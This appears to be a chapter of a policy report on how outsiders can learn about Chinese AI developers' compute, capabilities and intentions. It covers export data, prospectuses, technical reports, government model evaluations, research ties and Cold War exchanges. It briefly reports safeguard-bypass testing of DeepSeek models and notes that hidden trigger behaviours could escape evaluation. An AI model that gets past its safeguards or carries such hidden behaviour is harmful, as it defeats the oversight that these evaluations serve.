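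### Following an AI developer's ties outward

Suppose a developer buys chips abroad to train a much larger model next year. The seller learns the type and number of chips, the delivery address and the date. If the sale needs an export licence, officials in the seller's country learn much of this too. The new chips and the developer's existing stock together limit how much compute it could use. But the seller usually doesn't know what happens to the chips after delivery, and the developer may resell them, move them or leave them unused.

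A cloud company that rents out chips sees more, because it has to measure use to bill for it. It knows when thousands of chips have worked together for weeks, which suggests a training run rather than a service answering customers, but it may not know what the model is for. To learn this, a foreign government also needs some contact with the cloud company, which is easier if the data centre is in a third country than if a Chinese developer rents from a Chinese provider.

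Power equipment gives a rougher but often earlier estimate, since a site needs transformers and cooling before it can run. Assuming each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 150-megawatt site can run at most 100,000 chips. The owner may install fewer, and the supplier can't tell from the transformer alone whether the site is for AI or is another kind of large data centre.

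Investors see a developer's budgets, hiring targets and intended launch dates before anyone else, in a version written to attract money. Customers learn little about plans, but they notice when a service slows down, limits use or raises its prices. Caixin Global (2026) reported in June that the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax had raised prices for their API services, through which customers' software calls a model, because demand was strong and computing capacity was limited. Customers anywhere in the world could see the new prices and suspect a shortage, but they could not tell from the prices alone whether a company had too few chips or had set many aside to train its next model.

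### What two Hong Kong listings revealed

Zhipu and MiniMax both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu, describes Zhipu's listing as the first by a large AI model developer anywhere. A company that sells shares to the public has to publish a prospectus setting out its business, finances and risks, and it is liable to investors for what the prospectus contains. The financial figures in a prospectus are therefore unusually good evidence for an outsider.

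uSMART, a broker, took these figures from the prospectus of Zhipu, whose registered name is Knowledge Atlas. The last column is simple division.

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Net loss (million yuan) | Loss per yuan of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57.4 | 143.7 | 2.5 |
| 2023 | 124.5 | 788.0 | 6.3 |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 2,958.0 | 9.5 |
| First half of 2025 | 190.9 | 2,357.9 | 12.4 |

Caixin Global (2025) attributes the loss in early 2025 to development costs, especially computing. Revenue and loss for those six months total about 2.55 billion yuan. If Zhipu rented its chips, that total is a rough ceiling on its computing spending, though grants or other income could raise the ceiling somewhat. The actual spending must be lower, because Zhipu also had to pay its staff from the same money.

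Zhipu expected to raise about HK$4.17 billion after costs and to put 70% of it into research and development on general AI models. MiniMax expected about HK$3.8 billion and, according to *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025), planned to spend around 90% of it on research and development. A rival government could tell from these plans that neither company was about to give up on larger models. The headline sums don't show how many chips the companies would use, which make or where.

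iTiger's *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*, a report on an investors' site, says that MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba Cloud rose from $40,000 in 2022 to $58.4 million in the first three quarters of 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, the 2025 spending would pay for 29.2 million chip-hours if it all went on chips, or about 4,500 chips running continuously for nine months. At $1 an hour it would pay for about 8,900 chips, and at $4 about 2,200. These prices are assumptions, and some of the money may have gone on storage or ordinary servers. MiniMax may also have rented chips from other providers. An analyst could still say with some confidence that this one contract did not cover 100,000 chips.

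Alibaba supplies MiniMax and also owns 13.66% of its shares, which is probably one reason MiniMax's purchases are so visible. A contract with an unrelated provider might have attracted less notice.

A company's claims about its technology need more caution than its audited accounts. Knowledge Atlas told shareholders in a March 2026 filing that its models ran about as efficiently on Chinese chips as on leading foreign ones. The claim covers inference (running a finished model), not training. It could be true, but the company had a clear motive to reassure investors who worried about its supply of foreign chips.

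Only developers that need money from the public have to publish prospectuses. A developer funded by a rich parent company or a ministry can avoid publishing one, and a secret military project certainly would. But Zhipu and MiniMax seem likely to keep disclosing for some time. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) describes both companies as also preparing to sell shares on the Chinese mainland, to help pay for computing power and training. Foreign analysts could read the mainland prospectuses too, but Chinese regulators would decide what they had to contain.

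### The missing H200 orders

The H200 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. In December 2025 President Trump approved its export to China for a 25% fee. Chinese companies then reportedly ordered more than 2 million for delivery in 2026, though Nvidia could supply only about 700,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *China Reportedly Asks Domestic Companies To Pause On Nvidia H200 Chip Orders* (2026). Chinese officials soon told companies to stop buying. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reported that by mid-January officials would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as for university laboratories.

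In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that a growing group of buyers had American licences, so licensing was not what held sales back. Beijing then relaxed its position a little, and by 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026).

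An analyst who mistakes a planned order for a delivery can greatly overestimate how many chips a buyer has. In January, ByteDance was reportedly ready to order more than 200,000 chips. By August it had received about 10,000, roughly a twentieth of that number, and how many of those it had switched on is unknown. Its American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000, most of which must stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* specifies that they have to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them.

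The low sales show that Chinese companies had bought few H200s through legal channels by late August, but they are poor evidence that the companies didn't want the chip. The Chinese government had to approve each purchase, and it approved few. The January orders suggest that the companies did want it, even if some asked for more than they needed because they expected rationing.

Beijing's reasons are harder to infer. Officials might have blocked imports because Chinese chips were already good enough, or because they weren't yet and their makers needed guaranteed customers to improve. The Decoder favours the second reading, in which Beijing put its chip industry ahead of its AI developers. Low imports would be likely in both cases, so we can't tell which is right from the sales figures alone.

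Low H200 sales also do not show that Chinese developers were short of compute, since they could use older Nvidia chips, Chinese chips, chips rented in other countries and smuggled chips. The Decoder mentions reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had smuggled Nvidia chips on a large scale. Legal sales of one chip therefore give only a rather low minimum for the compute its buyers have.

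Each purchase that moves from Nvidia to a Chinese supplier such as Huawei makes total compute harder to estimate from abroad. Nvidia and an American licensing office know how many H200s Nvidia ships, but Huawei's sales are known mainly to Huawei, its customers and the Chinese authorities. Suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders can count foreign chips to within 5% and Chinese ones only to within 50%. If a country has 100 units of compute and 80 of them come from foreign chips, the estimate could be off by 14 units in either direction. If only 20 of the 100 come from foreign chips, it could be off by 41.

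Analysts can recover some of the lost information from further up the supply chain. Chinese chip factories have bought much of their machinery abroad, and the manufacturers of that machinery can estimate how many chips a production line could produce. That source is shrinking too. In January, The Decoder reported that new rules were pushing companies building chip factories in China to buy more Chinese equipment.

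## What shared research and openly released AI models reveal

A Chinese developer that switches to Chinese chips no longer appears in foreign suppliers' order records, but it may keep publishing papers, code and whole models to gain recognition and users.

### What passes between researchers

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train a model with half the usual number of chips. Foreigners could learn the result (that this can be done), the method (how to do it) or the resources it took (chips, data, money and staff). There is also know-how that nobody writes down, such as which settings to try first and what a failing run looks like after an hour.

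A paper normally gives the result, enough of the method for specialists to follow, and perhaps a line about hardware. A technical report, the long document that a developer often publishes with a new model, covers a whole system and tends to contain more about the resources used. It is also partly an advertisement and does not have to pass peer review.

Published code shows the method exactly, including steps that the authors thought too routine to mention. It can also show what hardware a laboratory uses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, DeepSeek is moving its software libraries from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to CANN, the open-source system for Huawei's chips. Foreign engineers who read the new libraries could learn something about DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips that they couldn't learn from the sales figures available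 abroad.

Know-how passes mostly from person to person. The sociologist Harry Collins described an example in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Physicists in Moscow had measured how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal, and Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat the measurement. A group in Glasgow succeeded after working alongside members of the Moscow team. One trick was to grease the thread that held the crystal, which a Russian physicist sometimes did by running the thread across the bridge of his nose.

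In a joint project, each partner picks up some of this know-how and also sees the other's problems, such as failed runs or a shortage of chips. A short conversation at a conference can reveal a little of the same information. Researchers rarely publish what didn't work, and hearing about it can save the listener months. But the listener has no document to check afterwards, and may not know whether the speaker worked on the project or only heard about it.

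An analyst checking a limit on compute would care most about resources, but methods matter too because they change what can be built within the limit. If a new method halves the chips needed for a given model, a ceiling on chip numbers that once prevented such models may now allow them.

### Reading DeepSeek's V3 report line by line

DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* in December 2024, together with the model's weights. The report contains an unusual amount of information about resources. Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

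| What the report states | What an outsider can do with it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The model has 671 billion parameters, or weights, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. | Check both against the published files | Very little |
| DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, with a larger share of mathematics and code than its predecessor had. | Compare the total with those of similar models | Where the text came from |
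| The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. | Check the hours against the parameters and tokens | Hours spent on earlier trials |
| The cluster had 2,048 H800s. | Work out that the training would take about 57 days | How many other chips DeepSeek had |
| The training cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. | Redo the sum at another price | What DeepSeek spent in total |
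| A later training stage used 1.5 million examples. An internal version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, helped to produce some of them. | Infer that R1 was already at work inside the company | How good that version was |

The chip-hours are the most useful line for an arms controller, and the published weights don't contain them. An outsider can still test whether they are plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

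$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that comes to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800's theoretical maximum is about 1,000 trillion at ordinary 16-bit precision and twice that at the coarser 8-bit precision DeepSeek used for much of the work. Real training runs reach only part of the maximum, so the figure is believable. If DeepSeek had reported 500,000 chip-hours, each chip would have had to run at over 90% of its 8-bit maximum for the whole run, and engineers would have had good reason to doubt the figure.

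If the token count is right, this check makes it unlikely that the developer grossly understated the hours. It can't detect a developer that understates both tokens and hours, because the weights don't record how much text the model was trained on.

The cost figure in DeepSeek's V3 report caused the most confusion. Many readers took $5.6 million as the price of building the model, although the report states that this excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also doesn't show what other chips DeepSeek had. The report's mention of R1 revealed more about DeepSeek's plans than it first seemed to, because it showed that the company was already using R1 to train other models a month before releasing it.

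### Testing the model itself

A rival government can test an open-weight model itself instead of relying on the developer's description. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, does so regularly. It has issued five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

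For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). It ran the model on cloud servers it controlled, with the settings Z.ai recommends. CAISI first repeated two of the developer's published tests and got matching results, which showed that it had set the model up properly and that those two claims were sound. Because CAISI did not use Z.ai's own service, the company could not see the questions or swap in a different model.

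CAISI's first such evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In November, CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model up to then, though still behind the leading American ones.

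The April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is more interesting as evidence because it compares the developer's account with an outside test. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 performing about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The scores below, all from CAISI's tests, suggest why the two assessments differed.

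| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Yes | 46% | 32%, estimated from part of the set |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 60% | 44% |

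V4 kept up on three of the public benchmarks but fell well behind on both non-public ones. One explanation is that its training data included the public questions or close copies of them. But V4 also did badly on the public cyber benchmark, so it may be weaker at the skills required by that test and the two non-public ones. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

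CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method from educational testing. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. On the resulting scale, a 200-point gap means a threefold difference in the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800, so V4 should solve about a quarter of the tasks that Opus 4.6 has an even chance of solving.

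Readers have reasons to be wary when an American agency grades Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to do this work, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the 2025 results by claiming that "American AI dominates". Outsiders can repeat the public tests on the same weights, but not the private tests, which show some of the widest gaps. In CAISI's favour, it fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing V4's results. It also reported that V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, after finding the year before that DeepSeek's models cost more.

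### The British estimate of four to seven months

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a separate estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, to identify which ones the Chinese models resemble.

The institute first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest were ones a data analyst might manage, and the hardest needed a security specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4 Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. CAISI's assessment also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6. The four-month figure is more convincing because CAISI used largely different tests.

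The institute then had the models attack simulated company networks without human help. Fully breaking into the main network takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at cyber tasks even at release. The headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months on the institute's tests, so the gap seemed to be closing.

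AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. V4 Pro, for example, was five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks but about eight months behind on CAISI's wider set. Some of that difference may arise because the two institutes calculate the gap differently.

Later estimates vary just as much. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By the end of the year, Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months. The research group Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. These figures depend on which models and tests are used, so a government would learn more by following one series for several years than by comparing headlines from different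 sources.

### Why a test gives a lower bound

Testing a published model gives a lower bound on its developer's capability. If the model can break into a simulated network, the developer had a model that could do so by the release date, and it may have had a better one that it didn't publish.

Tests of a released model can underestimate its developer's capabilities because the testers may not elicit the model's best performance. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt that Z.ai supplied. AISI made no special effort to improve the performance of the Chinese models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The developer may also have a stronger model that it hasn't released.

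The bound is less reliable if test questions have leaked into the training data, since a high score may then reflect memorization more than skill. CAISI and AISI use private tasks partly for this reason. Even a reliable bound applies only to the skills the test covers.

A published model gives only a lower bound on what its developer can build, so it can provide strong evidence that a state broke an AI agreement but little evidence that it complied. Suppose two states agreed not to build models above a certain level of cyber skill. A published model that tested above that level would be strong evidence of a breach. One that tested below it would show little, because a developer that had broken the agreement would be unlikely to publish the offending model. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes a similar problem in Washington. Evaluations have put Chinese models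 behind American ones for a year, yet people there still worry that China has some hidden advantage. Qian considers much of this fear ill-informed. She is probably right about many of the particular claims, but tests of published models can't rule out an advantage in unpublished ones.

A test also doesn't show how the developer got its results. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it can be much cheaper than developing the same skills from scratch. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling advanced American models on a large scale. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also attributes much of China's apparent progress to distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories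 deny the claim. If it is true, a strong score shows what a developer can do while it can query American models, and its next model may be weaker than expected if it loses that access.

The House committee adds that Chinese models can differ in their behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is plausible of any large model. A tester who has all the weights can't yet work out from them everything the model would do, and thousands of test questions could miss a behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase.

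### Who can run the tests

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how much access to a model's weights matters. Moonshot offered the model as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American testers examined it in between, but could run only some cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases its overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 software flaws. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never took full control of the target program. The best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. K3 got through the whole of a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

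Not everyone can use published weights. K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up needs 64 or more specialised chips. Mozilla says the model is open but most people who hold it cannot run it. The American and British governments can afford the hardware, but a university department or a smaller state might have to rely on those governments' results or rent the model from a company. With fewer independent testers, it would be harder to tell whether a government had exaggerated its findings.

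### Co-authors and researchers who move

Open weights convey almost none of the know-how the developer used to train the model. To get it, a foreign laboratory needs people who have worked with the developer's staff, and American and Chinese researchers have a great many personal links. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that researchers in the two countries collaborate more than those of any other pair. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and it was still the largest in 2022, the last year of the data. Even so, most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

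Growth in joint work slowed before then. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* found that the number of joint US-Chinese AI papers had roughly quadrupled since 2010 but rose by only 2.1% in 2021, the smallest annual increase of the period. The US-Chinese total was still two and a half times that of Britain and China, the next most frequent pair.

Researchers have also become more likely to work in China. MacroPolo, an American think tank, used papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to identify roughly the top fifth of the field. Its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives these shares:

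| Top-tier AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% |

Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, and found in 2025 that 87 still did. The change seems to come mainly from younger people who build their careers in China, rather than from researchers leaving America. That matters for informal transparency because someone who left Beijing in 2015 may know the senior people at a Chinese laboratory but not the engineers who run its clusters.

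A count of joint papers is a poor measure of how much either state learns about the other's AI work. Two professors may publish together for years about medical images without mentioning a large training run. Researchers on sensitive projects are also the least likely to have a foreign co-author.

### Which safety research rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues ask which technical work on AI safety American and Chinese researchers could do together without giving away too much. They weigh four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system).

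They consider research on verification mechanisms and work on shared protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise against cooperating on the last two.

| Area | Example | Main difficulties | How to limit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Ways to confirm how much compute a training run used | The work may expose hardware details, or one side may plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance | Develop the tools in public and pay people who find flaws |
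| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States may push standards that favour their own companies | Keep to knowledge that both sides already have |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner may use it to build stronger models, or tamper with it | Share general testing software and add safeguards |
| Evaluations | Joint tests for dangerous skills | Techniques that bring out a model's best performance can also improve a rival's model | Test for less sensitive faults, such as false or biased answers |

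The case for verification research rests on the difference between confirming a claim and discovering something new. To confirm that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, a checker needs a test with a yes-or-no result. Finding out what data the developer used requires a search, which may expose information that the developer had good reason to keep private. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation and discovery can't always be separated, since inspectors who count chips in a data centre may also see its security systems.

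Their ranking is a judgement based on arguments and examples, not on a count of leaks from actual joint projects, and they leave the benefits of each area for later work. The safest projects will often reveal the least, which makes them less useful for informal transparency. Two sides learn little about each other's laboratories by writing a protocol that records only what both already know. They would learn a good deal from jointly testing a new model, but a government might refuse the test for that reason.

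### Jointly written assessments

Bucknall and colleagues count joint reviews of the scientific literature among the easier forms of cooperation. The best-known is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the May 2024 interim edition, as did the EU and the UN. The first full edition followed in January 2025.

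Such a report can turn shared knowledge into common knowledge, which means that both governments know a fact, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. American and Chinese officials may have read the same paper on the misuse of open-weight models without either side knowing whether the other took it seriously. If experts from both countries jointly endorse the finding, negotiators can start from it, and neither government can easily claim later that it was unaware of the problem. Common definitions also help, because exchanging figures on training compute is of little use if the two sides measure it differently.

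Text that many experts have to agree on may be cautious, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments may push for wording that suits them. The report also reviews published research, so a Chinese or American contributor who knew the size of their employer's next training run would have no reason to include it.

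## What personal and cultural contact reveals

An official document normally gives only the position an organisation settled on. Someone who was present when it was decided may know, and may mention in conversation, who argued against it, whether the staff believe in it and what the wording was meant to convey. A researcher who would never put her employer's plans into a jointly written report may still say over dinner that her team is exhausted, or that half the managers think the next model is a mistake.

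How much people learn depends largely on how long they stay and whom they talk to. A student who spends a year in a dormitory hears people contradict in private what they said in class. Emigrants know an institution from the inside, but their knowledge goes out of date, and some left because they disliked the place. A journalist can ask ten people the same question and compare the answers. Translators notice when a ministry drops a word between two drafts. A visitor on a one-day tour mostly sees what the host wants to show, but may still notice that half the desks are empty.

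Personal and cultural contact provides evidence about a rival state's intentions, such as whether its officials regard an agreed limit as sensible or as a nuisance to get around. Few of the people involved could count the rival's AI chips. The evidence usually consists of a few people's impressions, which are hard to check.

### The exchange agreement of 1958

On 27 January 1958, William Lacy of the US State Department and Georgy Zarubin, the Soviet ambassador, signed an agreement in Washington on exchanges in culture, technology, science and education. *Lacy—Zarubin Agreement of 1958* (Reinhardt and Nemudrov, 2023) traces Soviet-American science diplomacy to this agreement. It covered travel but not disclosure, so anything the travellers learned about the other country came through informal transparency.

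According to *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* (Byrnes, 1976), American scholars made the first push for exchanges because they wanted their students to be able to study in the Soviet Union. The State Department proposed exchanging a hundred junior scholars a year, without asking the universities whether they could handle that many. The Harvard Crimson's *United States Approves Student Faculty Exchanges* reported only 20 students for the first year and 30 for the second, with students staying a full academic year and professors a term or less.

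Richmond (2011), a retired American diplomat, writes that the quota never rose above 50 a year, although more than a thousand scholars took part over three decades. Political relations also affected participation, with a delay. Byrnes found that American participation declined after the 1964 agreement and did not grow substantially until 1973, although relations had begun to improve in 1969.

Performers reached far more people. PONARS Eurasia's *Do We Need Sanctions Against Hemingway and Tolstoy* notes that the American pianist Van Cliburn won the Tchaikovsky Competition in Moscow soon after the signing, and that the Bolshoi Ballet and Igor Moiseyev's folk dancers toured the United States. The applause for Cliburn suggested that ordinary Russians were less hostile to Americans than Soviet newspapers were, but it did not show what the Soviet leadership would do in a crisis.

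The two sides learned different things because they sent different people. Most of the Americans worked in the humanities, especially Russian history and literature, while most of the Soviet scholars were scientists and engineers. The Americans came home knowing how Soviet people lived and talked. Fokin and Yanovskaya use memoirs and interviews to reconstruct the everyday and emotional side of their stays in the 1960s. These sources suit that purpose, though hindsight may have made the accounts neater. The Soviet visitors saw American laboratories and methods, and a good deal of American life. The Soviet authorities chose whom to send, so the American hosts met a selected group.

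Richmond thinks the exchanges gave each country a network of people who had lived in the other, spoke its language and could tell true claims from false ones. He worked on such programmes, so he is hardly neutral, but his claim is modest.

Intelligence services also used this travel. Oleg Kalugin, a young officer in the KGB, the Soviet security service, was among the Soviet students at Columbia University in the first year. His fellow students elected him to the student council, and he later became the KGB's head of counterintelligence. The CIA's REDSKIN programme used legal travellers to the Soviet Union as observers, though that doesn't show that many exchange students worked for the CIA.

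### Yakovlev's year at Columbia

Alexander Yakovlev, a Communist Party official in his thirties, studied American history and politics at Columbia in the same year as Kalugin. He later became known as the intellectual godfather of glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness, and accompanied Gorbachev to five summits with Ronald Reagan. Supporters of exchanges often cite him as proof that they work.

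Richmond's article in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) gives a more careful account, in which Yakovlev went home still a convinced communist. He later called his year at Columbia more important than the decade he spent as Soviet ambassador to Canada. In 1998 he said he had been most impressed by the more than 200 books he read there and could not have read in the Soviet Union.

We can fairly conclude that the year gave a future reformer knowledge his own country had denied him, and that he thought it had changed him. But we can't conclude that the exchange produced glasnost. Gorbachev came to power 26 years after Yakovlev left New York, and he had his own reasons for wanting reform, including a failing economy. Yakovlev was also recalling the year four decades later, when he knew what had followed. And he is famous because of what he did later, so we can infer little from his case about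 the other thousand or so participants. Kalugin, for example, spent the same year at the same university and went back to the KGB.

The year provided very little evidence about Soviet intentions at the time. An American who knew Yakovlev well in 1959 could have reported only that a party official was a convinced communist. That report would have been accurate, but nobody could have used it to predict the reforms that began in 1985.

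### Contact with Chinese AI developers

Interviews are probably the best current source on what Chinese developers intend. In July 2024, Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese business outlet Waves that money had never been a problem for his company, but the American ban on advanced chips was. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods and use of data were each about half as efficient. He also said that DeepSeek would keep publishing its models. An English translation of the interview was circulating by November, a month before the company released V3 and its weights.

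The American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel visited China in late 2024 and wrote that he was surprised by how short of capital investors and people at AI laboratories felt. This differs from what Liang said in his interview, but both accounts can be true because DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund with its own money, while most of its rivals had to persuade investors. An analyst who had read only the interview would have concluded that chips were the only shortage that mattered.

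Translated policy texts can show that officials disagreed, even when nobody admits it. China's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version, published that July, asked them only to take effective steps to improve the data. Somebody had evidently argued successfully that the draft was unworkable, though the two texts don't show who.

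The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (preventing accidents) and security (protection from enemies). An English translation may therefore leave negotiators unsure whether a Chinese official worried about "AI safety" fears runaway software, foreign attack or both. Someone who has sat through meetings with that official may know which he usually means.

Far more Chinese people study in America than Americans study in China. In 2022/23, about 290,000 Chinese students were at American universities, while 469 Americans studied in China for credit towards an American degree, down from more than 11,000 before the pandemic. There are also fewer journalists. In March 2020 the United States cut the number of Chinese citizens who could work there for several Chinese state news organisations from about 160 to 100, and China then expelled at least 13 American reporters. Like counts of joint papers,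 these figures are a poor measure of what anyone learns, since one well-connected correspondent in Beijing may find out more about Chinese AI than a hundred language students.

### From casual contact to a duty to report

Societal verification would mean asking students, journalists and everyone else to deliberately report treaty violations. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested in 1946 that citizens could help police nuclear agreements, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), the report of a workshop at Princeton University.

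In the late 1950s, Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman developed the idea of "inspection by the people". Bohn had written a RAND Corporation memorandum on the subject, and Melman edited a book on inspection. WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media* says they wanted every disarmament agreement to provide for such inspection by ordinary citizens, because they could make official inspectors more effective.

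Bohn's version would have required each government to make it a crime to break the agreement or hide a breach from the international inspectors, and to publicise that law. Failure to publicise it would itself have been a major violation. By listening to the radio, foreigners can find out whether a government is telling its citizens to report hidden bombs, which is easier than finding out whether it is hiding any.

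The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed rewards for informants, asylum for them and their families, and a ban on punishing them. Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and get back if the information proved wrong. Interest then faded. The Princeton report attributes this to American worries about spying and the arrival of satellites, which let governments watch large nuclear sites without help from informants.

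### Rotblat's argument

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb and later campaigned against nuclear weapons, revived the idea after the Cold War. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat 1993) argued that inspectors and instruments would never be reliable enough for a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. Catching 90–95% of violations might be enough for other weapons, but a state that hid even a few nuclear weapons once they were abolished could blackmail everyone else. Rotblat therefore wanted the treaty to require every member to pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority.

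His argument has four premises: insiders will know about a violation, some of them will speak, the law can protect them, and fear of exposure will deter governments from cheating.

Rotblat had good grounds for thinking that insiders would know about a hidden nuclear arsenal, because it needs complex facilities and many people with unusual skills. He also proposed that scientists keep a register of their colleagues and note who changed jobs or stopped publishing, much as Flyorov had noticed the missing fission papers. But a state can divide the work so that few people understand all of it. A technician who machines a metal part may not know what it is for.

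He relied on a 1958 opinion poll in six countries for evidence that some would speak. Majorities in all six thought citizens should have a duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons, and at least half of those polled said they would do so themselves. The figure was 84% among scientists and engineers and 69% among everyone else. But it is easy to tell a pollster that you would inform on your government, and scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5% of the sample. All six countries were democracies, and nobody polled the people a government would pick for a secret weapons project.

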